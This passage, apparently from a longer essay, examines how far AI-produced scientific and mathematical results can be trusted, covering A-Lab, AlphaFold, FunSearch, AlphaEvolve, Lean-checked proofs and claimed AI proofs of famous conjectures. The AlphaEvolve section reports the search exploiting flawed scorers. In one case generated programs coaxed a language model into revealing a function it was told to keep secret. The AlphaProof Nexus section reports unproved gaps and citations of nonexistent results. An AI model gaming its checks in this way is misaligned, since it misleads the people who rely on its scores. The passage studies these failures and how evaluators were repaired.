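The number 36 therefore refers to two different sets of compounds. Leeman and colleagues counted two that people had helped to make and left out the seven that each made up less than half of its sample. The correction includes only compounds the A-Lab made by itself, and it doesn't require high purity.

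The two sides also define success differently. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the powder contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard, a powder containing a known disordered compound is a success. Leeman and colleagues count the same powder as a failure to make the predicted material, though both sides can be right about what it contains.

The two analyses disagree about some of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the 36 original fits unusable, while the later analysis found that 36 patterns could be explained satisfactorily only if the target was present. The later analysis had better data. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim their own fits were definitive. But the later analysis came from the team whose claim was in doubt, so a second group's analysis of the original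 data would be more convincing. The critics clearly won the argument about novelty.

The diffraction measurements were independent of the prediction, but their interpretation depended on it, because the A-Lab's software looked for the target and accepted it if the match seemed good enough. A good match proves little if a known material would match equally well. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) concludes that researchers must fit both ordered and disordered models to the data and search beyond the standard database before calling a compound new. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming results with a different kind of measurement as well. The A-Lab has since changed its procedure. In the experiments described in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the analysis began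 with a search of two databases of known crystal structures.

### Two conditions for trusting unchecked results

Biologists have good reason to rely on an unchecked prediction if someone has independently checked a sample of similar predictions and the new case resembles that sample in the ways that affect accuracy.

AlphaFold easily meets the first condition, with thousands of later structures to compare against. The second is harder to establish. In the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues used, 86% of amino acids had a pLDDT confidence score above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins. Applying the sample's overall error rate to human proteins would therefore underestimate AlphaFold's errors. Using a separate error rate for each confidence level is better, but it assumes that a score of 90 is as reliable for an unmeasured protein as for a measured one.

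This may not hold for some proteins. The Protein Data Bank contains only proteins that laboratories chose and managed to measure. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that it is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other, different chains. If such proteins are rare in the checked sample, good average calibration is little evidence of good calibration on them. Similarly, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was little evidence of how it would play against unusual ones.

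Cases can also differ from the sample because of how people choose them. Someone designing a new protein could generate thousands of sequences and keep the one with the highest pLDDT. This might favour sequences that AlphaFold overrates, as happened with Reddy M and Karmakar's statistical formula. Calibration on natural proteins would not rule out this bias.

The A-Lab's correction provides a small checked sample, in which people agreed with the automated conclusion in 36 of 40 cases. This is some reason to trust the A-Lab when it reports making a similar compound under the same loose definition of success, but not when it claims the compound is new, because the check didn't test novelty. Before anyone could extend an AI system's track record to moral questions, they would need a sample of moral verdicts that someone had checked independently.

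## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and programs that score candidates

The organisers of CASP compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with measurements after the predictions were finished, but when a computer can do the checking, it can score every candidate during the search and use the scores to choose what to try next. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, works this way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores whatever the model writes. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts FunSearch's results among the first that language models helped to produce on open mathematical problems.

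FunSearch looks for a program that constructs a good answer, and works in a loop:

1. People write the evaluator and a simple starting program, which can be trivial.
2. FunSearch picks two stored programs, favouring those with high scores. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the opening line of a new version.
3. The language model writes the rest of the new version.
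4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores its output. FunSearch discards programs that take too long, use too much memory or produce something invalid.
5. FunSearch stores the remaining programs with their scores and returns to step 2.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on variations of one idea. Periodically, it deletes the worst half of these populations and restarts each from a copy of a top program in one of the surviving populations.

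The language model was Codey, which Google had trained on code but not on these problems. It wrote about a million programs for each result. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but a bad program scored poorly or failed to run, so it wasted only some computing time.

### The cap set problem

The best-known FunSearch result concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Lists are added position by position, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3. A *cap set* is a collection of lists in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each dimension n.

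For n = 2 there are nine lists, which form a 3 × 3 grid. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a cap set because, for each of the six pairs, the only third point that would bring the sum to zero is outside the set. For (0,0) and (0,1), that point is (0,2). Adding (2,2) breaks the cap set, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0).

In dimension 8 there are 6,561 lists, far too many to try every possible collection. The largest cap set mathematicians had found contained 496 lists, and FunSearch found one with 512. Checking it takes the same steps as in the small grid. A set of 512 has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and each pair requires one addition and one search for the missing third list. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second, so checking a cap set is much easier than finding one.

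The language model wrote only a "priority function", which gives every list a number. A fixed program then went through the lists from highest to lowest priority and added each one unless it completed a forbidden triple. Any output was therefore a valid cap set, and its size depended on the priority function.

The check confirms that a cap set of size 512 exists, but it can't show that 512 is the maximum. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6. Examples of cap sets also give only a lower limit on how fast the maximum grows, which is roughly Cⁿ in dimension n for some constant C. FunSearch helped raise the proven lower limit for C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's program and used it to raise the limit further. The best upper limit they cite, 2.756, came from a human proof that covers every possible cap set.

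### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. People still have to supply the evaluator, a program that scores candidates, so AlphaEvolve can't be used for tasks where someone has to do an experiment by hand.

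AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 numbers in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers, and therefore also for real numbers.

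The method performs 48 multiplications, each of a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. It then combines the 48 results, using further weights, into the answer. Each of the 16 numbers in the answer must have the right coefficient for all 256 pairs of entries, one from each matrix, so the method is correct if 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients are exactly right. To rule out small numerical errors, the evaluator rounded every weight to a whole or half number before testing the method.

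The record depends on how the problem is specified. Novikov and colleagues point out that other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but, unlike Strassen's, can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Researchers had already reached 47 for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The score counts multiplications and doesn't measure how fast the method runs on a real computer.

### Sixty-seven problems

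In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the relevant field might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two.

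One of the improvements concerns the *kissing number*, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593. The true maximum could be as high as 868. Another problem was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible but had failed to find such a set in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the team had advised it on the likely symmetry.

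A good score doesn't show that a construction is new, so novelty has to be checked separately, as with the A-Lab's materials. The team thought for a while that AlphaEvolve had made a notable improvement on a problem about sets containing a line in every direction, but later found essentially the same construction in an earlier paper.

Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Its developers could make this comparison without access to AlphaEvolve because the same fixed rules score both systems' answers. *CVEvolve* (2026) extended the approach to processing scientific data, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to code that computes with encrypted data.

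### How the search exploited loose evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues repeatedly saw AlphaEvolve get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. They call this a "cheating phenomenon", and it occurred, for example, in their work on triangles in graphs.

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Its edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three points are joined to each other. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. Mathematicians already know the answer, which forms a curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

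AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, and a lower score was better.

The straight lines caused the flaw, because the true curve bulges upwards in places and a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, where no graph exists. For example, a large graph can have its points split into two equal groups, with two points joined only if they are in different groups. Its edge density is 1/2 and it has no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between these, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111, but the lowest that any graph can reach is about 0.119.

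AlphaEvolve chose its graphs so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the area smaller than the true minimum. The graphs were all real, but the evaluator also counted the space between them in their favor.

The repair relies on the fact that the true curve never falls as edge density increases and never rises more steeply than a slope of 3. From each graph's point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. For the two graphs above, the lines give a value of 2/9, or about 0.222, at an edge density of 7/12. That is much too high, but errors in this direction are safe because the true curve can never rise above these lines. No set of graphs can therefore score better than the correct answer, and adding suitable graphs brings the estimate closer to it. With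 the new rule, AlphaEvolve converged on the right curve.

The team noticed the mistake quickly because they knew the correct answer and saw a score that beat it. On an open problem, where the best possible score is unknown, a team could mistake an impossible score for a discovery.

Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. The team changed the score to penalise very short sides, and AlphaEvolve then failed to find such a polygon. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values a quantity could have, and scoring each candidate by the worst case. For example, when the team looked for the largest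 sofa that fits around a corner, they counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

Careful evaluators can be slower. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that could make rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions. They also found that the strict definition of success can be a poor guide for the search. When looking for seven cylinders that all touch each other, AlphaEvolve made faster progress when the score measured how far each pair was from touching instead of counting how many were touching. If the search finds a near miss, someone must still prove separately that an exact solution exists.

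Sometimes the score didn't match the written instructions. The team asked for a way of tiling an n × n grid that would work for every n, but tested the programs only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for perfect squares. Its results for other sizes were inconsistent, and improving them wouldn't have raised the score.

An evaluator that relies on a language model can inherit that model's weaknesses. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. After a while, they phrased questions in a way that got the model to repeat the function, and the best programs did this fastest. The team then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", but many of its answers were wrong.

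All of these evaluators computed a score by running code, so the problem was wider than in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, where the search exploited a statistical formula but not the verifier that ran the programs. A search finds whatever the scoring rule rewards, including results that score well only because of a mistake in the rule, and a stronger search is more likely to find them.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours per problem to write a good scoring rule, but it can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and working out which scores led to valid solutions.

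### What a moral evaluator would need

To use this method on moral questions, people would need a scoring rule that they fix in advance and still endorse after an optimiser has searched for high-scoring answers. If they could change the rule after seeing the results, they could make almost any claim pass. But a fixed rule that seems reasonable in the cases its authors considered may reward something terrible in one they didn't.

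Suppose the rule scores farming policies by the average welfare of the animals alive on farms. Killing the worst-off animals would then raise the score. If the rule were changed to score total welfare, the best policy could be to breed as many animals as possible, provided that each has a life barely worth living. Some people would take this as proof that the rule is wrong, while others would accept the conclusion.

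Georgiev and colleagues could correct their scoring code by comparing it with the exact definitions of their problems, which did not depend on the code. When a moral rule gives a shocking result, there is no agreed definition to compare it with, and the fault may lie with the rule or with the people who are shocked. Authors who revise the rule every time they dislike a result are using their own convictions as the standard, so the rule could never show that those convictions are mistaken.

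Using a language model to grade moral answers would avoid the need for an exact formula, but the search could then select answers for wording that the model overrates.

The worst-case scoring that fixed the mathematical evaluators might be more useful. People who disagree about how much animals matter could agree on a range of weights, say from zero to the same weight as humans, and approve a policy only if it is an improvement at every weight in the range. A policy that lowers human welfare by 10 units and raises animal welfare by 30 would fail, because it is an improvement only if animal welfare counts for more than a third as much as human welfare. A policy that raises human welfare by 5 units and animal welfare by 30 would pass at any weight. People would still have to agree on the range and on how to measure welfare. Even then, the rule could not settle whether raising animals for food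 is wrong if the answer depends on which weight in the range is used.

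## AlphaProof and machine-checked proofs

FunSearch could not show that its cap set was the largest possible, because that is a claim about every possible case, and such claims usually need a proof. For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to have experts read it. A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks proofs mechanically. Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct (Computational Complexity, 2026).

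### How Lean checks a proof

Lean users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Consider the theorem that 0 + n = n for every whole number n, counting from 0. It may look too obvious to need a proof, but Lean defines addition by just two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, and neither gives 0 + n directly. The standard proof is by induction: it shows that the claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. In Lean it goes as follows:

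1. Lean displays the *goal*, the statement still to prove, which is 0 + n = n.
2. The user enters a command, called a *tactic*, for induction. Lean replaces the goal with two new ones: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 on the assumption that 0 + k = k.
3. The first rule of addition settles 0 + 0 = 0.
4. The second rule turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, and the assumption turns this into k + 1. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

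Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and an AI system may choose them. They produce a full record of the logical steps, called a *proof term*, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that record against fixed rules. Tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a bad proof term. Subramanian (2026) points out in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, that this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs suits AI-generated mathematics.

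Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by writing *sorry*, which closes any goal without proving it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which was stated in Lean with *sorry* in place of a proof. Users could still rigorously prove what would follow if it were true. Lean tracks such gaps and can list everything a theorem depends on. A finished proof normally depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, assumptions that the kernel takes as given.

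The kernel itself could have a bug. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification. Someone checking a proof can avoid this by exporting the proof term as plain data and running separate kernels on it.

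Running the kernel takes little compute, but writing a proof in Lean has traditionally taken a lot of work. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even if Lean already has all the definitions. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because no one else knew the subject well enough, and they needed half a year to confirm it. AI systems have made this much faster. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which he expected to take several years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude completed it in eleven days, in about 14 million lines.

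### AlphaProof

DeepMind built AlphaProof by applying AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. The current goals correspond to a board position, a tactic to a move, and a finished proof that Lean accepts to a win. According to the Lean website, DeepMind's paper about AlphaProof appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

A theorem prover needs problems to practise on, whereas AlphaZero could practise by playing against itself. DeepMind used a language model to translate written problems into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. A neural network suggested tactics and estimated how promising each set of goals was, while a search explored the best options. DeepMind then trained the network on the proofs that Lean accepted, which prepared it for harder problems. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also practised on many variants before returning to the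 original.

A mistranslated problem did little harm during this training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting Lean statement. Accurate translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so people translated the problems by hand when DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

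AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. However, some of the solutions took days of computing, and contestants have only nine hours.

### Proving the right statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, but not that the theorem is the one they meant. For example, a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Lean's library of mathematics, Mathlib, sets 1/0 equal to 0. This convention is convenient and leads to no contradiction, but it makes "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" provable in Lean, although it is false in ordinary mathematics.

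*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes several subtler mismatches found in tests of AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system. The user gives it a Lean file containing a theorem, with *sorry* in place of the proof, and marks the parts it may change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, edits the proof and uses Lean's error messages in its next attempt. The full version can also use AlphaProof to fill gaps. A final check makes sure the theorem itself is unchanged.

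Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so the full version uses a cheaper language model to judge which unfinished attempts look most promising. That model may overrate a bad attempt, but this only wastes time, because Lean still has to accept the finished proof. In failed runs, AlphaProof Nexus often moved the whole difficulty into a helper statement that merely reworded the target, and left that statement unproved. In others, it relied on "established" results that did not exist. A human reader might have missed either problem, but both left a *sorry* in the file, which marks an unproved step.

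The researchers tried the system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, all already written in Lean. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and experts on the team then confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original question.

That match was not always clear. Problem 125 concerns sums of two whole numbers, the first using only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second using only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether such sums have positive "density" among all whole numbers. *Natural density* is the value that the share of numbers up to N in the set settles on as N grows, if it settles. *Lower density* is roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to, and it exists even if the share never settles. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for natural density. The wording of the problem then changed to specify lower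 density, and the system also proved that the lower density is zero.

In another case, AlphaProof Nexus solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for functions whose values are real numbers. Green told the researchers that he had meant complex numbers. They had to use numerical methods to find a likely counterexample to the intended version, and the system then proved that the counterexample was correct.

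Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried an automatic safeguard against bad definitions. A language model translated 492 open questions about number sequences into Lean. Before attempting a question, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's known first few terms. This catches many bad definitions, but a definition can match the first terms and still give wrong ones later, so people reviewed the results by hand. They found 44 proofs of conjectures that were correctly stated and previously unproven.

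### A disproof that experts read

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved another of Erdős's questions, the unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

The question is how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with sides one unit long that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n: for any positive number ε, however small, it stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

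A computer could not check the model's disproof by counting pairs in one arrangement of points, because the conjecture allows exceptions for small n. A disproof has to show that arrangements with too many pairs exist for arbitrarily large n. Experts checked the argument instead, and they could judge at the same time whether the steps were right and whether the result answered Erdős's question. But this kind of review is slow and expensive, and Tsoukalas and colleagues warn that proofs written by language models can contain subtle errors.

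### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up", giving some part of the fluid an infinite speed after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

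On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can occur. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, OpenAI credited the proof to about 10,000 AI agents that worked together for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), a team from the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They begin with a simpler example of what can go wrong. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this, which claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are never negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct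 factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, even though the argument they had asked the model to translate was wrong.

They found similar discrepancies in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to a certain equation, using the first m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. If the Lean proof relies on this result to reach the final theorem, the weaker version is enough there, but that doesn't show that the paper's stronger lemma is true. For another estimate, which concerns pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different argument, and neither bound clearly implies the other.

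Bastounis and colleagues conclude that Lean has verified the theorem but not the written argument, which therefore needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will stop. That result covers all possible texts, and people can still compare one paper with its code.

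Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and that the study is still a preprint. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two separate proofs. If so, readers still have to check the one that has not been machine-checked.

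### The separate work by Buckmaster and Alpöge

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, published related results. According to Buckmaster's account, reported by Computational Complexity, Lean had by then checked the proofs of the three results they made public. They held back a fourth, about blow-up in a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its verification had not finished.

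On 20 November, the two announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem itself, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. This should count as an announced result until outsiders report checking it. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day, but that is a separate result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. The function's *zeros* (the inputs for which it equals zero) are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

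According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code on 20 November, but no conventional paper. The note said that he had found a proof with Claude. The code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

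Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it had unnoticed bugs. But someone also has to check that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge made this easier by proving the version already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on that version more than a year earlier, so nobody had written it to suit this proof. Members of the Lean community also read the definitions by hand and confirmed that the statement correctly excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no finite value, and the zeros at negative even numbers.

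Checkers also combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to obtain a verified proof of Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of n's divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n) for every whole number n above 5,040, where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. People can understand this statement without knowing anything about complex numbers. The derivation would probably have failed if Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had accidentally been much too weak.

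Several people and groups checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate review at the University of Waterloo. Together with the reports by Maier and HeadTopics, they give this picture:

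| Who | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Sutherland, MIT | Compiled every file, ran Lean's kernel on each, listed the axioms used and ran independently written kernels | Every completed check passed, and the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean and Mathlib communities | Compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof | On 21 November, certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
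| Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | Repeated the checks | Found no errors |

The exported copy was plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with these checks. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. A false theorem would get through only if several separately written programs failed on the same code, which is very unlikely. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the problem for about six weeks, but an independent kernel called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three.

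Accounts of how far outsiders have confirmed the proof differ, partly because some are older. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* called it unverified on 20 November, which was accurate until the next day. The joint statement lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the kernel had accepted every file while runs over the complete export had not finished. Lean's official tool for comparing a proof with its intended statement was also still running on the main proof, and Buzzard said he was waiting for it. No checker had rejected the proof.

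The joint statement certified the original Riemann hypothesis. Four of the five theorems that Sutherland checked extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families, which the certificate does not cover.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules predate AI and any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. The rules also require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The lack of a decision is therefore not evidence that anyone has found a mistake.

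### What the checker leaves to people

Lean does not check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he did not know of a solution. If someone had written these solutions in Lean, the kernel would have accepted them even though they were not new.

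Readers also have to check which theorem a Lean proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, including some on the Calderón problem, which asks whether electrical measurements at the surface of an object determine how well each part of its interior conducts electricity. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that OpenAI published a Lean proof that the measurements are not always enough when conductivity can vary very irregularly. That proof does not cover a separate theorem that the measurements are enough for certain smooth materials that conduct differently in different directions. A reader who saw only that OpenAI had verified a Calderón result in Lean could easily think it was the second theorem.

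OpenAI also says that its model has proved the existence part of another Millennium Prize Problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Other mathematicians can't yet check the 1,147-page proof, because the company is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

Mathematicians complain that they may learn very little from a proof even when it is public and correct. NPR interviewed several about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They believed the proof was technically correct, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve problems, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. At a meeting in October, Buzzard said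 the AI companies were doing only part of the job.

The Riemann proof is even harder to learn from. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier concludes that nobody can yet explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it is not a reliable measure of the proof's length. He expects the argument to become much simpler and plans to write it up properly. Maynard was excited that someone had solved the problem, but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

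This complaint is about what a proof is for, and mathematicians can share it without doubting the theorem. Navier–Stokes was valuable as an open problem largely because people expected its solution to provide new tools for understanding turbulence. Few mathematicians were surprised to learn that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since most already believed it, but many had hoped that a proof would reveal why.

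People can use a theorem before they understand its proof, though using a moral claim this way would be far more controversial. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if the proof is correct, they no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Mathematicians have also built on OpenAI's verified results. For example, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam used Lean to extend a bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices, which OpenAI had proved for complex numbers, to other number systems. Other benefits depend on understanding the proof. The mathematician Hector Pasten told *Scientific American* that a correct and understood proof of the Riemann hypothesis would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected.

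## Moral arguments checked by machine

A proof assistant can check an argument about any subject if someone writes its premises and conclusion in a formal language. In ethics people usually dispute the premises, so a checked proof may persuade nobody. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) claimed to avoid this problem by deriving human rights from premises that people commit themselves to simply by acting.

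*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) presents a version of the argument written for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger conclusion in April 2019. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) explains that they wanted to show that a computer could handle a complex ethical theory without anyone simplifying it first, not to defend Gewirth.

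### From acting to having rights

The argument takes the point of view of someone who is acting. In outline, following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, it goes like this:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
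5. I must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right only because I am an agent, someone who acts for purposes. I must therefore accept that every agent has it.

In step 2, "good" means only worth achieving by the person's own standards, so a burglar regards a successful burglary as good. "Well-being" covers whatever people generally need in order to act successfully, such as life, health, food and education. Step 6 leads to Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires people to respect these rights in themselves and in everyone their actions affect.

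The argument aims to show that every rational agent must believe that all agents have these rights, not that all agents actually have them. Gewirth thought this was enough, because he held that what rational agents ought to do is whatever they logically must accept.

### The premises Isabelle required

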